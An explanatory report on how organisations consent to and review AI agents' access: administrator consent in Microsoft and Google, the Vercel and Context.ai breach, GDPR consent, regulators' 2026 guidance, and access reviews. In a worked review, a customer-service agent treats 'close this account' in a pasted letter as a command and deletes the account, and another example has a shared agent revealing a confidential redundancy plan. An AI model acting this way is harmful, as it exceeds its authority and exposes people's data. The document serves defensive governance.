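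The portal may not list every app a user has consented to. In a 2020 post on Microsoft's community forum, *How to view/revoke consent for an app that no longer appears*, an administrator described removing a test user from an app's list of users. The app disappeared from that user's portal, but the administrator could still see the user's consent on record. This is one person's report, and Microsoft may have changed the portal since.

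After consenting to an app for everyone, an administrator can still limit which employees may use it. If the app has direct access to all mailboxes, this limit doesn't protect the employees left out, because the app can read their mail without them signing in.

### Administrator consent in Google Workspace

Google Workspace provides organisations with email, calendars and file storage. By default, users can sign in to any outside app with their work account, and the app can request any of their data that an administrator hasn't restricted. Administrators can instead allow only apps that request only a name, email address and profile picture, or block all apps they haven't reviewed. If they restrict a whole service such as Drive, apps they haven't trusted stop working with it and Google revokes their tokens.

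Users can ask for access to a blocked app, but an administrator's decision applies to everyone in the same part of the organisation. In schools, a teacher can make the request on behalf of students. A student may be two steps from the decision, since one adult asks and another approves.

Domain-wide delegation is the broadest kind of administrator consent. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* explains that it gives an app access to users' data without asking for their consent. The administrator chooses the scopes, which limit the kind of data the app can access but not whose data it is. An agent with only the calendar scope could therefore read every employee's calendar.

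Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* advises administrators to avoid the feature if ordinary OAuth consent would do the job, and to keep it for critical business needs that require an app to bypass user consent. An organisation can require a second senior administrator to approve each delegation. This catches some mistakes, but both administrators are still deciding about other people's data.

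Administrators can also install apps from Google's Marketplace for their staff. Employees can see these apps in a separate group on their list of installed apps, but only an administrator can uninstall them, according to Google's *Uninstall a Marketplace app or add-on*. Google's *Manage data access for admin-installed Marketplace apps* describes how an administrator can withdraw such an app's access to data without removing the app. An employee can't narrow that access for herself, but her employer could narrow it for everyone if she complained.

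### Vercel and Context.ai

An employee's consent can cause losses far beyond the employee's own account, as happened at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies. On 19 April 2026, Vercel said that an intrusion into its internal systems had originated at Context.ai, a small maker of AI tools. Context.ai published its own statement, *Security Update* (2026), the same day.

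The two companies agree on the outline of events. In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite in which AI agents made documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and could also act in users' other applications if users allowed it. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its systems on AWS, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, and closed the product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably stolen some users' OAuth tokens before the closure.

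Vercel (2026) says the attacker used the access gained through Context.ai to take over one employee's Google Workspace account, and through it the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs. These often include passwords and keys to other services. Vercel's label for the stolen variables, "non-sensitive", means only that customers had not used the feature that prevents anyone from reading them back. Vercel advised customers to treat any keys among them as exposed.

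How the employee came to give Context.ai so much access is less certain. According to Context.ai's *Security Update*, at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's OAuth settings appear to have permitted this. Context.ai hedged both claims and had an interest in sharing the blame. Vercel's bulletin neither confirms nor disputes either claim.

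Other claims have even less support. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reports that someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million. A seller has reason to exaggerate, and Vercel hasn't named the attacker. The security firm Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026, but neither Vercel nor Context.ai mentions the malware in its statement.

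If Context.ai's account is right, the employee met few of the conditions for deciding alone. Someone who wants help with a presentation is unlikely to foresee that clicking "Allow All" could lead an attacker to the passwords of Vercel's customers. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, yet it had to investigate the breach, and its own customers had to replace their keys. Vercel warned them that deleting their accounts would not be enough, since stolen keys could still open other systems. None of those customers could have seen or withdrawn the permissions the employee gave Context.ai.

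An administrator could have prevented it by using Google's setting that limits outside apps to basic profile information, or by blocking unreviewed apps. Either would have stopped the "Allow All" request. Google's default would have let it through unless an administrator had restricted the services involved. Neither company has said which settings Vercel used. Consent was only one of the weaknesses, because the attacker still had to get from one employee's account to customers' keys. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults for storing environment variables.

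### What a shared agent can show its users

An administrator's decision can also expose staff members' information to their colleagues, for example when a company gives an agent read access to all its files so that it can answer employees' questions.

1. A human resources manager saves a draft plan for redundancies in a folder that only five people can open.
2. The agent can read the folder too, because the administrator approved access to all files.
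3. A warehouse worker asks the agent whether his team will be moving next year.
4. The agent searches everything it can read, finds the draft and answers from it.

In another case of the confused deputy problem, the file service received a request from an authorised account and could not detect that the answer was for the warehouse worker. Nobody broke in or changed who could open the folder.

If *A* is the set of files the agent can read and *U* is the set the worker can read, the agent might show him anything in *A*, including files in *A* \ *U* that he could not open himself. To prevent this, the agent should search only *A* ∩ *U*, the files that both can read. If it answers in a group chat with *n* members, it should search only

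*A* ∩ *U*₁ ∩ *U*₂ ∩ … ∩ *U*ₙ

because everyone in the chat will see the answer. One new member with little access can greatly reduce what the agent may use.

With delegated access, the file service enforces the first limit automatically, but it won't enforce the group limit because it checks only one account's access. Domain-wide delegation needs more care, because the agent's service account can act as any employee. If the agent acts as the worker when he asks a question, he gets only what he could open himself, but if it always acts as the human resources manager, he gets what she could open.

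The check has to come before the model reads a file. A model that has read the redundancy plan can reveal it by paraphrasing it, or just by advising the worker not to renew his lease, and a filter looking for copied text would probably miss both. The check also has to cover any summary the agent stored when it worked on the plan for the manager.

People named in the plan might accept that human resources needs to read about them, but the administrator has made it possible for every employee with access to the agent to do so too. If the agent reads through domain-wide delegation, the manager may not notice the change from the folder's sharing list, because the agent uses access she already had.

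### Consent under the GDPR

"Consent" has a narrower meaning in European law than on an access screen. Article 4(11) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines it as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the wishes of the data subject, the person whom the data describes. Article 7 requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to be able to show that the person consented. It also requires that people can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it.

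An administrator who accepts an app for a whole organisation grants it permissions, but he doesn't give his staff's consent in the GDPR's sense, because he expresses only his own wishes. In its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, describes one case in which someone may consent for another. A parent can do so for a child under 16 who uses an online service (countries can lower that age to 13), but employers have no similar power over their staff.

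#### Employees

An employer usually can't solve this by asking each employee, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. The EDPB considers consent "problematic" for most uses of staff data and accepts it only in exceptional cases where refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew is working in part of an office, and staff who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming. By the same reasoning, a company might let staff opt out of an agent that takes notes in meetings, as long as those who opt out miss nothing and nobody holds it against them.

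The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, took much the same view. Its *WP29 opinion on data processing at work* says employees are seldom able to give, refuse or revoke consent freely, so employers will normally need another legal ground. Employers can be fined for getting this wrong, as PwC was by Greece's regulator over its handling of employee data. Birketts' *Greek Data Protection Authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data* discusses the case alongside the guidance on consent at work.

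#### Withdrawal

The EDPB describes a music festival that sells tickets online and asks buyers to agree to marketing with one click. To withdraw consent, they must phone a call centre between 8am and 5pm on a working day. The call is free, but this still breaks the rule because withdrawing consent is harder than giving it. An operator whose agent collects a customer's consent in a chat window should therefore let the customer withdraw it in the same window.

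Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, but the controller must stop the processing that relied on consent and delete the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. To honour a withdrawal, an operator needs to know which of the agent's memories and stored summaries came from the person who withdrew consent, which may be hard to establish.

According to the EDPB, the original consent also stops being valid if the processing changes considerably. If a shop's customers agreed to an agent that answers questions about deliveries, the shop would need to ask them again to let it assess their creditworthiness.

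#### Other legal grounds

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and operators will often rely on another. An agent that arranges a repair for a tenant may need her address to carry out the tenancy contract. One that prepares tax returns for a payroll department may be meeting a legal obligation. For many other business uses, an operator will probably claim a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the interests of the people affected.

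People can't withdraw consent they never gave. They can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but the operator may be able to continue if it has compelling reasons. This puts most of the responsibility on the operator. It must still collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose, a rule similar to least privilege, and tell people which legal basis it is using.

The controller also has to choose its legal ground in advance. The EDPB says a controller can't ask for consent and then switch to legitimate interests when the consent turns out to be invalid. According to the EDPB, telling people that their consent matters while relying on another ground is "fundamentally unfair". An employer that has already decided to deploy an agent should therefore not send its staff a form asking for their consent.

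### What regulators said about agents in 2026

Data protection regulators have begun to apply these rules to agents. In January 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report of its "early thoughts" on agentic AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *ICO Tech Futures report* (2026), quotes the report's main point about accountability: "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". An operator that gives an agent broad access can't answer a complaint by saying that the agent chose what to read.

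The law gives extra protection to data about matters such as health and religion, and organisations often rely on explicit consent to use it. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* reports that agents with open-ended goals may come across or infer this data unexpectedly, and that the ICO warns explicit consent may be difficult to use with such agents. For example, the letting agency's agent might infer from a request for a grab rail that the tenant is disabled. She could hardly have consented specifically to that inference before anyone knew the agent would make it.

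Spain's regulator, the AEPD, followed in February with the 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guidance covers the special problems agents bring to an organisation's handling of personal data, but doesn't assess particular uses of agents. One problem is working out who is responsible. According to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026), the roles of controller and processor (which handles data on a controller's instructions) need specific analysis when an agent acts autonomously. Context.ai's office suite shows why this might be difficult, since an employee chose the tool, Context.ai ran it, and another company's service connected it to outside applications.

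### Whether operators should decide for others

Expertise is a good reason to involve an administrator. Microsoft's *Manage consent to applications and evaluate consent requests* tells administrators to compare the permissions an app requests with its features, and to refuse the request and contact the publisher if it looks excessive. For example, an app for managing SharePoint sites might need to read all of them, but it has no obvious need to read every mailbox. Few employees would know how to make that comparison. They also can't rely on the app's name and logo, because developers supply both and Microsoft doesn't check that the developers own them.

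Critics can reply that this expertise is in security and doesn't tell the administrator whether an employee minds an agent summarising her messages to the company's counsellor. The employee knows that best, but she isn't asked when the administrator consents on her behalf.

Defenders also argue for consistency, because if every employee decides separately, an organisation is only as safe as its least careful employee. Suppose 500 employees each have a 1% chance of approving a malicious agent, and an administrator has a 5% chance because he sees only its publisher's assurances. If the employees' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them approves it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

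| Who decides | Chance that the attacker reaches at least one account | Average number of accounts reached |
|---|---|---|
| Each employee separately | 99.3% | 5 |
| The administrator, for everyone | 5% | 25 |
| The administrator first, then each employee | about 5% | 0.25 |

The administrator is much less likely to let the attacker in, but one mistake exposes all 500 accounts, so on average he exposes five times as many as separate decisions would. Whether the chance of a breach or the number of exposed accounts matters more depends on the attack. At Vercel, one employee's account was enough to reach customers' data, which favours having an administrator decide. If the harm grows with the number of mailboxes the attacker reads, separate decisions would lead to less damage in this example.

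Requiring both decisions does best on both measures. The administrator limits what staff may connect, and each employee who wants the agent then consents for her own account. The true figures would be worse than those in the table, because a convincing fake would tend to fool everyone. Still, Entra and Google Workspace already support this arrangement, and employees can still withdraw their consent.

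Asking the affected people themselves keeps the prompts that operators would like to avoid. The burden of prompts is a strong argument against asking people to approve an agent's every command, as Anthropic's tests with paid users suggest, but a weaker argument against one prompt when an agent first connects to someone's account. A few such prompts a year are unlikely to wear anyone out, although many people will accept them without reading.

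An administrator's power to refuse for everyone is easier to defend than the power to accept for everyone, because a refusal doesn't give a new party access to anyone's data. Refusing may still leave staff without a useful tool, which some will be tempted to use from a personal account.

None of this helps customers, who don't appear in any row of the table. The main objection to letting an operator decide for them is that the operator takes most of the savings, while customers carry much of the risk and can't revoke the access. Operators reply that they face fines and lost business if they are careless. These penalties do give them a reason to be careful, as does a duty to review their agents' access, but penalties usually come after the harm and depend on someone tracing it. For example, a tenant whose medical details turn up in a scam may never learn that they came from her letting agency's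 AI agent.

Operators can also reply that individual revocation would sometimes be unworkable or wrong. A bank couldn't let customers exclude themselves from an agent that looks for fraud, and one tenant's email may be part of a conversation with six others. These are good reasons not to rely on consent, and the GDPR's other legal grounds exist partly for such cases. But those reasons don't apply to an agent that is merely convenient. If the letting agency can easily route a tenant's messages to a member of staff, it has no good reason to deny her that choice.

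## How organisations review the access of the agents they run

A tenant who cannot switch off her letting agency's agent depends on someone at the agency to limit its access. Organisations usually do this through access reviews, in which someone regularly checks each permission and decides whether to keep, narrow or remove it. Many already review employees' accounts this way. But unlike an employee, an agent has no equivalent of a manager, job description or last day unless someone provides one.

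### Knowing which agents exist

A review can cover only the agents the organisation knows about. PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, based on a conversation with the co-founder of the security firm Sequretek, notes that a developer can create, change and delete an agent inside a business application without involving the company's central identity system. The personnel department normally tells someone to adjust an employee's access when she changes jobs or leaves, but nobody sends such a message about an agent.

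An inventory fills this gap with an entry for each agent. An online furniture shop might record its customer-service agent like this:

| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service, by name, with a named deputy | Someone has to answer for the agent's access |
| Purpose | Answer customers' questions about their own orders and returns | Reviewers judge each permission against it |
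| Identity | An account that nothing else uses | The shop can disable the agent without stopping other programs |
| Connections | Order system, payment system, email, courier's tracking service | Each may hold credentials that also need review |
| Next review | 1 February | The review happens even if nobody remembers it |
| End | When the shop replaces its chat system | Someone plans the agent's removal in advance |

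The consultancy SPR suggests also recording the agent's version, how much it may do unsupervised, and any parent or sub-agents. It says some organisations may want to distinguish an approved design from each running copy. One design may have hundreds of copies, so its owner can review the design once but may need to shut down a single copy.

Organisations also need to check that the inventory is accurate. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and published it in May 2026. The paper recommends periodically comparing a trusted registry with the agents actually running. This comparison can reveal running agents that nobody registered, and entries for agents that have stopped but may still have working credentials. The paper also recommends refusing access to any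 agent or key missing from the registry, which gives developers a strong reason to register their agents.

This comparison misses an agent that uses an employee's account, because the services it calls identify it only as the employee. To find those agents, the organisation also has to check connected-apps pages and the software on staff computers.

### Retiring an agent

Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes the risks identified by the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation. They include "orphaned identities", which remain after an organisation retires an agent, and dormant credentials that an attacker could use. Closing the agent program is therefore only part of retiring it. In an orderly retirement, the owner could work through these steps:

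1. Stop giving the agent new tasks, and finish or cancel its queued jobs.
2. Disable its account and revoke its tokens.
3. Delete its keys at the services that issued them.
4. Withdraw any separate credentials held by its sub-agents, and delete stored approvals.
5. Delete its memory and copied data, except records that the organisation has to keep.
6. Mark the inventory entry as retired, but keep it for anyone who later investigates the agent's actions.

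If an attacker has taken over the agent, the owner should revoke its access first and deal with the unfinished work afterwards.

When an agent's owner leaves, the agent can keep running for a limited time while the organisation looks for a new owner. The personnel department could notify the deputy, who would then have two weeks to take over the agent or find someone else who will. If nobody does, the organisation suspends the agent. If the agent does essential work, suspending it could cause an outage, so a more senior person needs to decide what to do before the two weeks run out.

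### A review of a customer-service agent

Suppose the furniture shop's agent has run for a year, and its owner reviews it with a security engineer and the managers of the order and payment systems. They have 90 days of activity records, which give the counts below.

| Permission | Uses in 90 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search the public help pages | 52,000 | Keep |
| Read any customer's orders | 38,000 | Narrow to the signed-in customer |
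| Read full customer profiles | 38,000 | Narrow to name, address and email |
| Issue refunds of up to £500 | 620 | Narrow to £100 each and £1,000 a day |
| Send email to any address | 9,400 | Narrow to the address on the customer's account |
| Delete customer accounts | 3 | Remove |
| Read the complaints team's mailbox | 0 | Remove |
| Cancel orders during a product recall | 0 | Narrow to temporary access |
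| Track parcels with the warehouse's key | 21,000 | Keep, with a separate key |

**Help pages.** These are public and the agent can only read them, so the decision takes seconds.

**Orders.** The agent uses this permission constantly, but each conversation concerns one customer, and the agent needs only that customer's orders. The order system can enforce this limit by checking who has signed in to the chat. The engineer confirms that the check happens in the order system and not in the agent's prompt.

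The agent has been fetching the customer's full profile to find an address. The profile also contains the customer's date of birth and notes written by staff, so the manager of the order system creates a smaller view with only the three fields the agent needs.

The largest refund in the period was £85, so a limit of £100 per refund leaves a little room. With only that limit, an attacker could collect £10,000 through 100 refunds. The agent makes about seven refunds a day, so the shop can also set a daily limit of £1,000 without often interrupting ordinary work. A member of staff handles anything above either limit.

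Being able to send email completes the "lethal trifecta", because the agent also reads strangers' messages and customers' personal data. Letting it email only the customer's own address blocks the easiest way to leak that data, provided the agent can't change the address and then email the new one.

**Account deletion.** The records show that the agent used this permission three times, and the reviewers read all three conversations. In two, the customer had asked for deletion. In the third, the customer had pasted in a letter containing the words "close this account", and the agent had treated them as an instruction and deleted the account. Deletion is rare and hard to reverse, so staff take it over. Someone also has to contact the third customer.

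Nobody remembers why the agent has access to the complaints mailbox. The engineer finds that a colleague added it for a trial that ended in April. The agent's purpose, as recorded in the inventory, doesn't cover complaints, so the reviewers remove the access.

The agent hasn't used its permission for recalls because the shop hasn't recalled anything, and the reviewers can't tell from 90 days of records whether it will need to. They remove the permanent access and write down how the duty manager can restore it for the length of a recall. They then rehearse the procedure on a copy of the system.

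The agent needs access to parcel tracking, but it uses the same key as the warehouse software. If the shop revoked that key to cut off the agent, the warehouse could no longer track its deliveries. The courier issues a second key, and the engineer puts it in the agent's configuration in place of the shared one. The warehouse also needs a new key, since copies of the old one may remain wherever the agent has stored it.

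The six agencies describe how a similar agent could fail after an organisation adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. The agent in their scenario sorts support tickets. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on permission decisions saved at start-up. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The shop's reviewers should therefore check both what the agent can request from the courier's software and what that software can send back.

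After the meeting, the engineer saves the old settings, tests the new ones and tries each forbidden action from the agent's own account. If an action is refused, the agent has no other credential that permits it by the route tested. The owner then records the reasons and signs the review.

### What official guidance recommends

#### The six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent only the privileges its task requires, checking its authority at every request, and preventing it from changing its own privileges. They also recommend using credentials that expire when the job is complete, withdrawing any extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends, and setting rules that automatically restrict an agent when it behaves unexpectedly.

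The guidance recommends that organisations log every change to an agent's identity or privileges and audit "regularly" for drift, but it sets no interval. It illustrates the danger of reviewing only once with a scenario in which an organisation checks a procurement agent's permissions at deployment and never again. An attacker who compromises a minor tool then inherits enough access to change contracts and approve payments.

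The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is probably stricter than most operators would like. The furniture shop's agent handles personal data and issues refunds, so a strict reader might say the shop shouldn't run it at all.

#### NIST

Long before AI agents became common, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included a control called "Least Privilege" (AC-6) in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. AC-6 limits users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the access their assigned tasks require. An agent with delegated access fits the description of such a process. Under an enhancement, AC-6(7), the organisation checks at a frequency it chooses whether selected groups of users still need their privileges, and removes or reassigns privileges where necessary.

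To apply AC-6, an organisation must be able to determine which access a task requires. NIST treats this as an open question for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". It also asks how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether a user is allowed to see the result when an agent combines data from several sources.

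In October, NIST published ten principles as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). It drew on more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

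The principles are a starting point for NIST's demonstrations and a later practice guide, so an organisation can't yet follow a finished NIST procedure for reviewing agents. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.)

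ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. They pointed out that isolating one computer may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can keep acting through other connected services. The resulting NIST report stresses detailed records of agents, their identities and the systems they depend on. An inventory is therefore also useful between reviews, because whoever responds to an attack can use it to identify which credentials to revoke.

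#### OWASP

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks in agentic applications. One of them is "Identity & Privilege Abuse", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*. The six agencies recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. The list helps reviewers decide what to look for, but does not include a schedule for reviews.

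#### How often to review

AWS is more specific about timing. It recommends three kinds of check:

- An immediate alert when anyone changes an agent's permissions.
- A weekly review of the problems that automated tools find.
- A formal review by people, with a sign-off, at an interval that depends on the agent's risk.

AWS doesn't specify how often to hold the formal review, but it lists reviewing only once a year and using the same interval for every agent as mistakes. An agent that can change production data should be reviewed more often than one that only answers questions from public documents. AWS's advice features its own products, but an organisation could follow the same schedule with other tools.

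Reviews on fixed dates will also miss some important changes. Kantara uses "identity drift" to describe an agent's capabilities growing while its authorisation stays the same. If the shop replaces the model behind its agent with a more capable one, AWS's alert won't go off, because nobody has changed a permission. But the new model may use the same permissions in ways the old one never tried. A new model, tool or purpose should therefore prompt a separate review.

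### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a deployer. Article 26 imposes duties only on deployers of high-risk systems. Some of these systems are safety components of products such as machinery and medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, and access to public benefits. An Annex III system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

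The deployer of a high-risk system must:

- use it according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious enough risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
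- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work;
- tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

These duties were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

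Article 26 doesn't mention least privilege, and it doesn't require a deployer to list its agents' permissions, review them at any interval, or revoke them when a task ends or an owner leaves. A company could assign a trained overseer to a recruitment agent, keep its logs and inform the applicants, while the agent kept access to every mailbox in the company. That access might well break data protection law, and the provider's instructions might forbid it, but Article 26 has no rule of its own against it.

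Some of the duties would still help a reviewer. Six months of logs cover about twice the 90 days that cloud tools commonly examine, and an overseer with real authority could order a permission removed. But the furniture shop's agent probably falls outside the high-risk category. That would change if the shop let the agent assess customers' creditworthiness before offering them payment by instalments.

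### Policy and practice

Surveys suggest that many organisations have written rules for agents but can't enforce them reliably. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports on an October 2026 survey by Delinea, which sells access-control software.

| What IT and security leaders told Delinea | Share |
|---|---|
| Their organisation had a formal policy on the data AI tools and agents could access | 99.7% |
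| Their organisation checked AI access against policy in real time | about 51% |
| Their organisation had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended | 42% |
| They could always trace an AI access event involving sensitive data to the person who authorised it | 36% |

Delinea also surveyed employees, and 76% said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. If that figure is even roughly right, many inventories are missing agents.

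The figures are weak evidence of how common these problems are. Delinea sells a remedy for the problem it measured, and it chose the questions, the respondents and the results to publicise. Help Net Security's article doesn't give the number of people surveyed or the exact questions. The 99.7% is suspiciously high. Respondents may have counted a sentence in a general security policy, or been reluctant to admit to having none. The question about whether an AI tool had exceeded its task's needs in the past year combined leaders who knew of a case with those who only suspected one.

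The 42% of organisations without automatic removal at the end of a session also don't necessarily leave access open indefinitely. They may use tokens that expire within the hour, and Help Net Security notes that some organisations revoke permissions on a schedule. Still, a vendor would find it harder to influence answers to a concrete question like this than to one about whether respondents felt prepared.

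Other surveys had similar results but have the same weakness. In an earlier report this year, Delinea surveyed more than 2,000 IT decision-makers who were already using or testing AI, and said that 90% of organisations put pressure on security teams to loosen identity controls for it. Sophos, another security vendor, surveyed 5,000 IT and cybersecurity leaders for *The State of Identity Security 2026* and found that only 34% of organisations regularly audited or rotated service accounts and other non-human identities. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, but that doesn't account for bias in who took part or for what respondents understood by "regularly". Non-human identities also include many ordinary programs besides agents.

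No independent survey seems to have measured how often organisations review their agents' access. The non-commercial evidence is mostly testimony. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government didn't yet have a unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies. Cossa had no product to sell, but he was describing only one government and didn't say how often it reviews access. A better study would take a random sample of organisations, compare their inventories with the agents actually running, and count the credentials that still worked after their agents had been retired.

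### Why reviews fail

#### Reviewers approve what they do not understand

A head of customer service may know exactly what the agent is for but not what `orders.read.all` allows. If she has 200 such lines to approve by Friday, the quickest option is to keep them all, and nobody will question it. This is the same problem as approval fatigue, on a longer cycle. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on identity, similarly warns of "consent exhaustion" in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

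More frequent reviews don't make up for careless ones. Suppose reviews come every *I* months, and each has a chance *q* of catching a particular unnecessary permission. On average, the first review comes *I*/2 months after the permission stops being necessary. Reviewers then miss it an average of (1 − *q*)/*q* times before they catch it, and each miss adds *I* months. The permission therefore lasts on average

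*I*/2 + *I*(1 − *q*)/*q* = *I*(1/*q* − 1/2)

| Reviews | Chance of catching it each time | Average time it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 90% | 7.3 months |
| Quarterly | 90% | 1.8 months |
| Quarterly | 20% | 13.5 months |

A careful yearly review removes the permission sooner than a careless quarterly one. The real figure is probably worse than the one in the last row, because the formula assumes that reviews are independent. A reviewer who didn't understand a permission in March is likely to approve it again in June.

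Organisations could estimate *q* by adding to the list a few dummy permissions that grant nothing and have no plausible purpose, then counting how many the reviewers remove. They can also make each permission easier to judge by describing in plain words what it allows. "Can read the home address of any of our 80,000 customers" will get more attention than `profiles.read.all`.

#### Nobody owns the agent

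When an agent's owner leaves, the review request may go to a closed mailbox or to a successor who has never heard of the agent. The successor can't tell which permissions it needs, so she either approves them all or ignores the request. Delinea's 36% suggests that many organisations would also struggle to find out who authorised the access. Naming a deputy and recording the agent's purpose helps, but only if somebody keeps the entry up to date.

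#### Removing access may cause an outage

Reviewers have good personal reasons to keep permissions that the organisation would be better off without. A reviewer who removes a permission the agent needs may interrupt a service such as refunds, and everyone will know whose decision it was. If she keeps an unnecessary one, probably nothing will happen, and if an attacker uses it two years later, few people will remember her review.

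The problem is worse when agents share an account. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* points out that nobody can then revoke one agent's access without revoking the others'. The reviewer also has to consider every program that might be using the account, including some she can't identify.

Removing a permission is less risky when the removal is easy to reverse. The organisation can suspend a permission for a few months before deleting it, make the change on a weekday morning when people who can fix problems are at work, and let the agent's owner restore it within minutes. It can also require a written reason to keep a dangerous permission, so that the permission lapses if nobody acts. This will cause a few more interruptions, so managers need to accept them in advance and not blame the reviewer.
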